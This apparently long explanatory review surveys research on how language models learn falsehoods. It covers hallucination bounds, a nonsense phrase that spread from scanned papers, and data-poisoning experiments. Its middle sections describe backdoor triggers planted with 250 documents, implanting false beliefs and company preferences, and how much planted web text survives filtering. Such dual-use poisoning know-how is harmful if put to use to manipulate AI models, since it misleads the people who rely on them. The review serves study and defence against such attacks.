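A chatbot that picks its answers by these probabilities would be wrong half the time in both cases. Users would see ten different mistakes with the scattered errors but only one with the myth, and people using other models trained on similar text would see that same mistake.

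In Krestnikov's experiments, a model that only copied frequencies would give correct solutions a 50% share of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest of the main models, with 86 million parameters, gave correct solutions 59.0%, and a second corpus produced 59.4%, so training favoured the truth somewhat. On the more usual measure, which compares the correct solution with one wrong solution at a time, the correct solution won 87.4% of the time. Most of that apparent advantage arose because probability was divided among many errors.

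Smaller models showed no preference for the truth on the main corpora. A model with 3.5 million parameters gave correct solutions only 18.6% of the probability. Models this small assign much of their probability to solutions that never occurred in training. Even when trained with no false rule, a model of this size gave correct solutions only 64.1% of the probability on a related test. The low figures therefore don't show that small models favour falsehood, and they could hide a slight preference for truth.

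When the false rules were consistent, models of every size failed to favor the true solutions. They gave the true solution the higher probability in 43.5% to 48.8% of comparisons. Most of the shortfall below 50% was due to the false solutions being slightly shorter, which makes a text more probable. In a similar test on Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov replaced names consistently, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The models gave the original paragraph the higher probability in slightly under half of the comparisons.

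The models usually favoured a consistent falsehood when it was more common than the truth, doing so in 72% of comparisons when it made up 60% of the solutions and in 90% when it made up 80%. When the errors were random, with four for every correct solution, the truth received 36.1%, more than the 20% it would have received if the models had copied the frequencies.

One consistent false rule was an exception. It added a fixed amount to the first multiplication in a problem and left the rest of the working correct. At 86 million parameters, the model rated the correct solution as more likely than the one following this rule in 55.6% of comparisons. Krestnikov has no explanation backed by measurements for this result.

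#### The withdrawn evidence

In the first version of the paper, Krestnikov attributed the preference for truth to compression, because a correct rule takes little room to store and covers many problems, while random errors have to be memorised one by one. Two experiments seemed to support this idea, but Krestnikov withdraws both as evidence for it in the current version.

In one experiment, the number of competing false rules increased from one to ten. The correct answer's success rate against a single error rose from 47.0% to 90.1% because the probability of error was spread over more answers, not because the model increasingly preferred the simpler system. When Krestnikov added up the probability of all the possible errors, the correct answer's share was 47.9% with one false rule, 47.8% with two and 38.7% with ten.

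In the other experiment, Krestnikov used one false rule that depended on a stored table of numbers, and made the table longer. If models penalise whatever takes more room to store, the truth's share should rise as the table grows. It rose from 55.6% to 71.8% when he counted only the error in the corpus, but fell to 51.3% when he counted every error the rule could have produced. He also withdrew an earlier claim that consistent errors push the truth below chance.

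A later experiment suggests that predictability matters more than storage. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the truth's share was between 54.5% and 56.8% when the errors in the corpus were random. It dropped to between 43.1% and 44.7% when the last digit of a number in the problem determined the error, a pattern that the models could learn. Even then, the correct solution was more probable than the particular error in the corpus, and the share may have dropped partly because the models had learned the arithmetic less well.

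If web text works in a similar way, training will weaken scattered errors more than myths, because a myth usually has one standard form. In the myth about broken mirrors, for example, the bad luck always lasts seven years. Propaganda that repeats one message has the same advantage, although how many false documents it takes is a separate question. Krestnikov's evidence comes from artificial mathematics and models far smaller than commercial ones, and he makes no claims about commercial models. His models also had no post-training, which can teach a chatbot to reject a myth that its training text favours.

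### Errors from a corpus without errors

Imitation cannot explain Kalai's three false birthdays. Kalai and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, prove that pretraining leads to such errors even if every statement in the corpus is true.

Kalai and colleagues start by observing that producing a valid statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Suppose someone mixes true statements from the corpus with an equal number of random false ones and uses the language model to sort them, accepting as true any statement to which the model assigns a probability above a certain threshold. They show that the model's rate of false output must be at least about twice its error rate in this sorting task. Spelling mistakes are easy to sort from correct spellings, and models rarely make them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot sort true ones from false ones unless the true ones appeared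 in its training data.

Einstein's birthday appears on many pages, and large models seldom get it wrong. Other birthdays may appear only once, perhaps in an obituary, and many do not appear at all. The singleton rate is the proportion of birthday statements that concern people mentioned only once. If it is a fifth, about a fifth of further statements will probably concern people who have not come up yet. This way of estimating what a corpus lacks goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing.

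For such people, the model has no basis for predicting the right date. It has learned that text about a birthday continues with a date, so it supplies one, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the corpus, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The exact bound is slightly lower. For N training statements, it holds with a probability of at least 99% that

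error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The last term, δ, measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the corpus. It is normally small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the loss. For a hypothetical corpus of 100 million correct birthday statements, of which 20 million appear only once, the two middle terms are about 0.005 and 0.015, so the bound is roughly 18% minus δ. The proof treats birthdays as random and assumes that questions come up as often as the corresponding statements do in the corpus.

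A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", or by reciting documents from an error-free corpus, but a model that did either would predict new text poorly. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucination as inevitable only for base models; after post-training, a model can decline to answer.

Cossio draws a more pessimistic conclusion from a different proof, which shows that every computable language model hallucinates on some questions, however it is trained. The two results are compatible because they define hallucination differently. In the proof Cossio describes, each question has exactly one correct output, so "I don't know" counts as a hallucination, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as a valid answer.

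Models can decline to answer but still guess, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test them. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 25% chance of being right earns a quarter of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by saying "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this right-or-wrong grading. Developers who tune a model for such tests reward it for guessing.

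Real corpora contain falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues treat copying them as an additional source of error, which they call "garbage in, garbage out". They note that post-training reduces some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Well-known myths are probably easier to deal with because developers can list them and train on corrections, which they can't do for every obscure person's birthday.

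### Wrong answers despite the right facts

A model can also give a false answer when its weights hold the facts it needs. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that many models recommend walking when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Short distances are usually associated with walking, but the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

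Hu and colleagues tested this more systematically with pairs of similar scientists. For each pair, they wrote a description that fitted both, added a fact that ruled one out, and asked the model to choose. On 2,925 questions, with search turned off, recent models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek chose the wrong scientist between 2.50% and 37.23% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. In many of these cases, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

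In a second test, with 500 everyday choices like the car wash, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. Hu and colleagues wrote both tests to provoke this type of mistake, so the rates do not measure how often it happens in normal use.

They attribute the errors to how often names and topics appear together in the training text. Text about special relativity nearly always leads to Einstein, so a model may choose him even when the description says that the person did not formulate the theory. Their mathematical argument assumes that the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the result. The experiments are better evidence that models fail to use facts they can state, but they cannot show that frequency is the reason, because the companies do not publish their training text.

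In an error of this kind, the model takes a true association from its training text and applies it where it does not fit. The text need not include any page that tells people to walk to the car wash. The error can still look like an imitative falsehood, because many models make it and it persists when the question is reworded.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

Researchers traced one accidental error, the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy," from a printed page into the weights of several models. The phrase sounds technical but means nothing; the real technique is scanning electron microscopy.

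A Russian chemist who writes under a pseudonym noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a paper and reported it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published research. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (2025) describes how Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then found it in several others. He suspected that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" stood directly opposite "electron microscopy". Software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

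In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the phrase to two scanned papers from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. They also found a second, unrelated origin in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, where the phrase was probably a mistranslation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Magazinov had suggested that an AI model might have picked up the phrase and passed it on to people writing fake papers. That could explain some later uses, but the 2017 and 2019 papers came out before GPT-3.

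Snoswell and colleagues used the completion test to find out whether models had learned the phrase, giving each model snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while two earlier models, GPT-2 and Google's BERT, did not. The 17 most probable completions from a version of GPT-3.5 all contained the phrase. The error also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

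Snoswell and colleagues concluded that the models had most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl. The difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3 fits this, since OpenAI trained GPT-3 partly on Common Crawl and GPT-2 on a different collection of web pages. But GPT-3 is also about a hundred times larger than GPT-2, and larger models can memorise more rare text. Without access to OpenAI's corpus, outsiders cannot separate the two explanations.

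The case also shows how a very rare error can become the most probable continuation. "Scanning electron microscopy" must be far more common across the web than the erroneous phrase, but when the prompt is a snippet of the scanned papers, almost the only matching text in the corpus would be the faulty scan. A researcher who asked a chatbot about microscopes in ordinary words would give it a different context, so the test does not measure how often chatbot users came across the error.

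By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers that contained the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". The scientific publisher Elsevier at first told Retraction Watch that the phrase was shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction. Snoswell and colleagues point out that if developers filtered out every document containing the phrase, they would also remove the articles that explain why it is wrong.

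## How many false documents change what a model says

Only a few pages were apparently enough to put the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" into GPT-3, but the researchers who found it there had to prompt the model with snippets of those pages. The number of false documents needed to change a model depends on the kind of change, and experiments with planted text measure three kinds.

Security researchers say a model has a backdoor when it misbehaves only if a prompt contains a secret phrase, called a trigger. A changed answer is a false reply to a direct question, such as "Sydney" when someone asks for the capital of Australia. A changed decision or summary occurs when the model uses the falsehood in other work, such as planning a flight to Sydney for a visit to the Australian parliament. Evidence about one of these outcomes is weak evidence about the others.

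### Triggers and the figure of 250 documents

The best-known number comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 planted documents to each training corpus to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Models trained with 100 of these documents did not learn to do this, but 250 were enough at every model size.

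Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%, which would be a great deal of text for a large model. In this experiment the 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, yet the effect was about equally strong. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. A second backdoor, which made a model of 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German, depended on the number of examples in the same way. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this second backdoor.

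The trigger in the experiment was a secret phrase that ordinary text does not contain, so gibberish follows it in 250 cases out of 250, and another billion clean documents would leave that proportion unchanged. The result therefore does not show that 250 web pages could make a chatbot repeat any false claim. A false claim about Australia's capital has to compete with every page that names Canberra. If 250 planted pages give the capital as Sydney and, to invent a number, 100,000 others give it as Canberra, the false answer has a share of about 0.25%, and a larger corpus would probably add more pages that name Canberra. In Krestnikov's experiments, too, a consistent falsehood usually prevailed over the truth only when it was more common.

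By the same reasoning, a false claim on a subject that only a dozen pages mention might need far fewer than 250 documents. Souly and colleagues tested neither case. They also did not test whether their backdoors survive post-training, and they say they studied a narrow selection of behaviours.

### Planting a claim

In the most detailed study, planting a false claim in a model already trained on correct information took thousands of documents. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that had already been through post-training. They chose 24 false claims, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, they had another language model write news articles, textbook passages and other documents as if the claim were true, then trained Llama on them.

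The experiments used 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents per claim. Llama's answers typically began to agree with the false claim somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens. Claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a different law of gravity, required more documents and were still easier to undo.

A model can learn a false claim without seeing thousands of different documents. When Slocum and colleagues repeated a smaller set while keeping the amount of training constant, models adopted the more plausible claims about as readily. For one implausible claim, cutting the set from 40,000 documents to 2,000 lowered the rate of false answers from 80% to 50%. Variety made little difference to how models answered direct questions, but it mattered much more for whether they applied the claim elsewhere. After training on the full, varied set, models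 used most of the planted claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and often defended them through a four-turn debate with another model.

Some much lower figures from a related experiment are easy to misread. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on documents about 40 false facts, placing each fact in front of its documents. They then put 80 other false facts into the model's prompt and counted the answers that acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source. This "belief rate" was 0.08 for the original model, 0.21 with one document per training fact, 0.28 with 100 and 0.32 with 500. (The paper's text gives 0.08 as the rate for one document, but its table assigns that figure to the original model.)

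The documents in that experiment taught the model to accept claims in its prompt, and the model had never trained on the facts in the test. The figures therefore don't show that one document, or 100, can plant a claim. To plant a single fact in the weights, Sutradhar and Roger generated 10,000 documents.

### When true and false text compete

In *Believe It or Not*, all the added documents supported the false claim. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) varied the mix of true and false passages. It used continued pretraining, which means training a finished model further on new documents, with the same prediction task as before. The models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The new text consisted only of passages about 52 well-established subjects. Some passages gave the right answer, for example that the cheetah is the fastest animal, and the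 others gave a wrong one, in this case the tiger.

When 10% of the passages were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. The rate rose to 27–33% when half the passages were false, and exceeded 55% when at least 90% were. With an even mixture, the rate was well below half, presumably because the models had learned the right answers in their original pretraining. Many of the worst-affected model's answers to that mixture matched neither the true version nor the false one.

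Models often continued to favor the right answer through a long stretch of training and then switched within a short one, so a test just before the switch would have missed most of the effect. Correct answers also became rarer when the researchers asked the same questions in Russian, but more of the replies were unclear and fewer gave the planted answer.

In a medical study, Alber and colleagues (2025) report an effect from a much smaller share of false data. They simulated an attack on a popular training corpus, according to a US health agency's summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). Replacing as little as 0.001% of the training data with medical misinformation significantly raised the risk of medically harmful output, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works. Standard tests of medical knowledge did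 not distinguish the damaged models from the others.

That percentage is larger than it looks. In a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the size Souly and colleagues used for their largest model, 0.001% is 2.6 million tokens, about six times the text in their 250 documents. Because the percentage is a share of the whole corpus, an attacker who concentrates the false text on a few medical topics could supply a large part of what the corpus contains about them. The outcome also differs, because harmful medical output is a broader measure than the answer to one question.

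### What survives post-training

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the effect of planted text remains after post-training, the stage a model goes through before people use it. The researchers trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters from scratch on web text from the Olmo 3 corpus, adding a small amount of text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then trained the models on ordinary example conversations without any planted text.

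The table shows how often a model gave a higher probability to the statement that favoured the promoted company. A model with no preference would score 50%.

| Model | No planted text | 0.001% planted | 0.01% planted | 0.1% planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters, before post-training | 55.3% | 58.3% | 64.8% | 73.9% |
| 65 million, after post-training | 56.5% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% |
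| 1.3 billion parameters, before post-training | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion, after post-training | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

At the lowest dose, the planted preference rose by 11.2 percentage points in the larger model and 3.0 in the smaller one. For the larger model, that dose was about 520,000 tokens, slightly more than the total in the trigger experiment's 250 documents. Post-training removed most of the effect in the larger model, leaving between 2.3 and 3.3 points, but about 40% of the effect remained in the smaller model at the highest dose.

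The example conversations covered general chat and safety, so the preference faded without anyone correcting it. This is somewhat reassuring about commercial models, which go through far more post-training, but it may not apply to every kind of planted text. The clean models showed almost no preference between the rival companies, and a planted preference differs from a false statement of fact. The political leanings that Ceron and colleagues measured persisted through post-training, but those reflected a slant across the whole corpus.

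Graf and colleagues also estimated how much planted text would get into a training corpus. They calculate that if someone tried to add text to every page in a crawl, the text would remain after collection and filtering on about 0.13% of the pages. At that rate, getting 250 documents into the corpus would take almost 200,000 attempts. The estimate comes from a simulation using one developer's filters, and the researchers did not plant anything on live websites.

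### From a false answer to a wrong decision

Most of these experiments measure success by asking the model about the planted claim or comparing the probabilities of a true and a false statement. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested whether such a measure predicts what the model does when a task depends on the fact. They continued training eight open models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", adding 1,000 false statements for each target country. For comparison, they trained a second copy of each model on the same number of true statements, in the same positions and sentence patterns. Any difference between the copies should then come from the falsehood, not the extra training.

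The task was a guessing game with a board of eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. A simple program sent the model seven questions of the form "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" and picked the city that best fit the answers. The model was never shown the board, and its training included no examples of the game.

Tian and Rizoiu designed the questions so that the expected answers for any two cities differ on four of the seven. If only one answer is wrong, the result stays the same. For Berlin to beat Paris, the model's answers must match Berlin's on at least three of the four questions where the two cities differ, or on two if the tie-break favors Berlin. The program always applies the same rule, so its pick changes only if the model's answers do.

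| Model | Prefers the false capital when asked directly | Picks the false capital in the game: true training → false training | Picks the true capital in the game: true training → false training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
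| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

On direct questions, training on false statements succeeded almost completely, but in the game the false capital gained only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Part of this gap exists because the game tolerates single mistakes, but the training also had a weaker effect on individual answers in the game. On a single question that distinguished the two capitals, the smallest model gave the answer that fit the false one 42.4% of the time, compared with 27–29% for copies trained on true statements.

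The direct test also exaggerates the change, because it records only which of two names is more probable, however small the margin. It can miss a change that matters, too. With 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, and so passed the test in those cases. Yet they accounted for 26 of the 63 boards on which its pick changed from the true capital to the false one. In the cases that passed, the true name had been about 100 million times as probable per token as the false one before the false training, but was only about 1.2 times as probable afterwards.

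False training also caused errors with no obvious link to the planted claim. Gemma's accuracy fell by 26.4 points, but the false capital gained only 10.3, so checking Gemma's decisions for "Berlin" would miss most of the damage. If a model answers some questions as if the capital were Paris and others as if it were Berlin, its combined answers can fit a third city best.

Whether the falsehood affected a model's answer could depend on how the model was asked to respond. Tian and Rizoiu asked three copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B for the currency or continent of a country's capital. When the models had to name the capital first, they gave the currency or continent of the false capital on 63 of 231 questions. When they gave only the answer, they did this once.

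These results seem to conflict with those of Slocum and colleagues, whose models readily used planted claims in other tasks. Differences in the training text may explain much of the discrepancy. Tian and Rizoiu repeated one fact in a few sentence patterns. Slocum and colleagues used long, varied documents that spelled out the claim's consequences, and found that models used a claim in other tasks because the documents were varied. Real misinformation includes both copied slogans and detailed stories.

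### The Australian bushfire posts

Tian and Rizoiu repeated the exercise with real misinformation. During Australia's bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had reported on 6 January 2020 that 183 people faced legal action over bushfire-related offences, including some who received only cautions, and that 24 had been charged over fires they allegedly lit on purpose. The posts wrongly described all the offences as arson and all the legal action as arrests.

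The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model on the false posts, corrected versions of the same posts, or neutral text. (The model is listed as Qwen2.5-1.5B in the paper's appendix, but as part of the newer Qwen3.5 family in the main text.) The 100 false passages made up 1.76% of the training text. For each training set, three copies each answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires, giving 36 answers.

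Of the 36 answers from copies trained on the false posts, 15 asserted that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 after training on the corrected posts and 1 after training on neutral text. Ten of the 12 requests did not mention arson, and these produced 13 of the 15 assertions. The claim was most common in briefings, appearing in seven of nine. The rate of 15 in 36 is rough because the three copies varied a good deal, with the claim in 2, 5 and 8 of their 12 answers.

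Only seven of the 15 assertions included the number 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133. One briefing, for example, reported that "13 people were arrested for arson". A fact-checker who searched the answers for the false number would have missed more than half of the false assertions.

To separate the two errors, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that paired each number with each wording. The table is based on 12 answers for each combination.

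| Number in the training passages | Wording | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges over allegedly lit fires | 0% | 0% |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 | Charges over allegedly lit fires | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

The model learned the false story from the wording even when the correct number appeared next to it, and the inflated number alone did not produce the story. The percentages are imprecise because there were so few answers, but the wording had this effect in all three copies.

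In another test, the researchers asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, then applied a rule that acted on any count above a threshold of 50 or 100. The true count, 24, is below both. From early in training to the end, replies of exactly 183 fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but wrong outcomes rose from 78 of 96 to 86 of 96. Many replies had changed from 183 to 133, which is also above both thresholds. The posts don't explain all the wrong outcomes, because copies trained on neutral text also produced them in 68 of 96 cases, often by answering 133.

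The corrected posts lowered wrong outcomes to 48 of 96 and mostly kept the arrest story out, but no copy of the model in any group gave the true count of 24 at the end of training. A hundred short passages could teach this model a story, true or false, but couldn't reliably teach it a number.

### What retraining on true statements restored

Tian and Rizoiu found that continuing to train the capital-city models without the planted falsehoods did not remove them. After further training on text that left out the affected countries, one set of models named the false capital in 146 of 165 answers, up from 121. Training on the true statements did correct the direct answers. In the main experiment, models that had learned false capitals preferred the true ones in 96.4–100% of comparisons after this correction.

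In the game, however, the corrected models picked the true capital on only 10.8% of boards, less than the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight cities. Models that had never trained on the false capitals but received the same corrective training scored 88.4%. The corrected models had become unable to answer the yes-or-no questions. They answered "true" about half the time whether or not it was correct, and also failed on questions whose answer is the same whether the capital is Paris or Berlin. They picked the false capitals on just 25 of 825 boards, so the false capitals had not survived in some hidden form.

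Before the correction, the same models had picked the true capital on 81–94% of boards, so the collapse came from the combination of false training and correction. The result is fragile because it rests on three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B in which false statements had replaced the true ones. When the researchers instead added false statements alongside the true ones, as is more likely on the web, correction restored the direct answers and left accuracy in the game at 82.7%, compared with 88.8% before. In similar tests with Llama and Gemma, the corrective training also damaged models that had not been trained on false statements, so those tests cannot show what the false training contributed.

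Tian and Rizoiu put the correct legal distinctions into the prompt rather than retraining the bushfire models this way. The arrest claim disappeared from all 12 answers, although three still gave a wrong number of charges. Correct text in the prompt can therefore improve an answer without changing the model's weights.

### From small experiments to full-scale training

Few of these experiments resemble how a false web page reaches a commercial chatbot. In continued pretraining, the false text comes last and makes up a large part of the new material. It was about 35% of the tokens in the capital-city training of the two smallest Qwen models, and half of the documents in *Believe It or Not*. In ordinary pretraining, a false page is one among billions, and it is followed by other text and then by post-training. Chang and colleagues found that a model loses part of what it gains from a passage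 as training continues, so changing what a model says may take more false documents in pretraining from scratch than in continued pretraining.

Concentrated training also has side effects that can be mistaken for the effects of misinformation. After Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen3.5-9B on false capitals, its score on a broad exam of 14,042 questions fell by 4.39 points. A copy trained on true capitals fell by almost as much, and chance could explain the 0.31-point difference. As another side effect, Slocum and colleagues' models brought up the planted claim in conversations that had little to do with it, though mixing in ordinary web text reduced this.

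Findings on model size are also mixed. Slocum and colleagues found that their method worked at least as well on larger models. Graf and colleagues found that larger models picked up more from the smallest dose but lost more of it in post-training. The largest models that any of these teams trained from scratch with a known number of planted documents had 13 billion parameters and were trained on 260 billion tokens of text, while leading developers use trillions of tokens.

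The comparisons within each experiment are more likely to carry over to large models than the absolute numbers are. A large model, too, may plausibly learn a story's wording more readily than its figures, or answer a direct question correctly and still make a wrong decision. But neither 250 nor 10,000 documents is an estimate of how many it would take to change a commercial chatbot's answer about Australia's capital. Such an estimate would require adding a false claim to the data for a full-scale pretraining run, where plentiful true text contradicts it, and then testing the finished assistant, which none of these studies did.

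## Whether models can tell reliable sources from unreliable ones

A count of planted documents does not distinguish between their sources. People give more weight to an encyclopedia than to an anonymous forum post, and a model that did the same would be harder to mislead, both in training and when it reads retrieved pages. To do this, a model must be able to recognise unreliable sources, recognise jokes, and act on that knowledge when answering. It can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, it may describe The Onion as a satirical newspaper and still repeat its advice to eat rocks.

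### Why pretraining makes this hard

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, trace models' difficulty in judging sources to pretraining. Training documents usually come without a web address or any other label of origin, so the model has to infer reliability from style and content. Documents on the same subject also rarely appear together, so to detect that a page contradicts others, the model has to compare it with what it has already learned, which isn't labeled by source either.

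Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, give the example of texts about Apple's Tim Cook, which include both biographies and memes with jokes such as "Tim doesn't cook anymore". Training a model to predict the next word pushes it somewhat to distinguish the two, because different words come next in a meme and in a biography. But this training doesn't directly push the model to treat the biography as more reliable, because predicting satire well requires continuing it as satire, including its absurd claims.

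### Learning which source to trust

Models can learn that one source is more reliable than another if each claim is labeled with its source. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and wrote definitions linking each alias to a name. Each definition began with one of two random strings of letters, which represented two sources.

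In the first stage of training, the model saw these definitions and, in separate documents, questions and answers about the aliases. Definitions from the reliable source always agreed with the answers, so if that source linked xyz to Cleopatra, the answer to "What did xyz do?" was "Queen". Definitions from the unreliable source never did, so if it linked abc to Socrates, the answers might place abc in the United Kingdom.

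The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases from both sources. This time every definition was correct, and no answers could reward the model for treating the sources differently. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those that the reliable source had defined. The difference was small but statistically significant across 20 runs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because the first stage changed how much the model learned from later text, although nobody had designed the training to do so.

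The direction of the weight changes may explain the effect. During the first stage, the researchers compared the weight change that would make a new definition more probable with the one that would make the matching answers more probable. The two changes pointed in more similar directions for definitions from the reliable source, so learning those definitions would partly teach the model the answers as well. The cause of this alignment is still unclear.

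In another version, the reliable source defined 95% of the aliases correctly and the unreliable one 5%. The model then relied more on the source's label than on the evidence, and absorbed wrong definitions from the reliable source more readily than correct ones from the unreliable source.

"Reliable" in this experiment means only that a source agrees with the rest of the training text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could therefore learn to treat a conspiracy theory as reliable if enough of the corpus seemed to support it. They also cannot explain why the model, when asked directly whom an alias stood for, did better on definitions from a third source it had never seen before than on those from the reliable source. The first stage may have taught it to discount the unreliable source more than to favor the reliable one.

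Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, described 60 fictitious chatbots, each in two conflicting versions, one with TechNews as its source and the other with BusinessNews. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included descriptions without a source, which matched one of the two versions and so indicated which was right. The researchers then trained the largest GPT-3 on this text and asked it what the other 20 chatbots did.

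| Unsourced descriptions that matched TechNews | Answers that matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

Even when TechNews was right only 75% of the time, the model gave TechNews's version nearly every time. But the model only had to recall a description in this test. Results were inconclusive in early runs where it had to behave like the chatbot that the more reliable source described. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can learn which source to believe, but only weak evidence that it will act on what that source says.

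### Training with the web address attached

Both experiments put an artificial label right beside each claim. Real documents already have a label, their web address, but developers normally leave it out of the training text. For the first 90% of pretraining, Gao and colleagues put the site's address, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document. The model could use the address to predict the document but was not trained to predict the address itself. For the last 10%, the researchers left the addresses out so that the finished model would also work without them.

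A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, scored an average of 56.7 on ten standard tests. An ordinary model scored 55.7 after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7, so the addresses reduced the data needed by a third.

Users could also steer the model by putting a web address in front of a question. On a test of common-sense knowledge, the model answered 60.9% of questions correctly with the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, compared with 54.7% with no address and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for provocation and satire. An invented address, factquizmaster.com, also improved results on tests of common knowledge.

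When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a meaningless string, the average score was again 56.7, so the score is not evidence that the model learned which sites are reliable. The model apparently gained from seeing which documents belonged together, whatever the label was. Steering shows that it associates an address with a kind of text. For example, a trivia site's address leads it to produce text that answers trivia questions. Nobody tested whether a model trained this way gives less weight to a false claim from 4chan when a user later asks about it.

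A follow-up, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), found that web addresses reduced the training needed by 40%, an even larger reduction. Labels that scored each document's educational quality did not noticeably change training speed, although they are closer to a rating of reliability than an address is.

### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

After training, chatbots often read labelled sources, since each web page they retrieve has an address. To test how models use these labels, Ahdritz and Kleiman had GPT-4o write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters. Each document imitated the style of a particular kind of source, ranging from Encyclopedia Britannica to 4chan, fan fiction and unsigned conspiratorial rants, and carried a matching address. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not answer from what they had learned in training.

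The test has three tasks. In the first, the model gets a question that only an untrustworthy document answers, and it should decline to answer. In the second, a trustworthy document also gives an answer, a different one, which the model should use. In the third, the model writes a summary from both documents and should leave out the untrustworthy one's claims. Every prompt includes an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources, and irrelevant pages surround the relevant ones. The table shows the error rates when the untrustworthy source was 4chan and the trustworthy one, if any, was Britannica.

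| Model | Answers from 4chan alone | Fails to give Britannica's answer | Uses 4chan's claim in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
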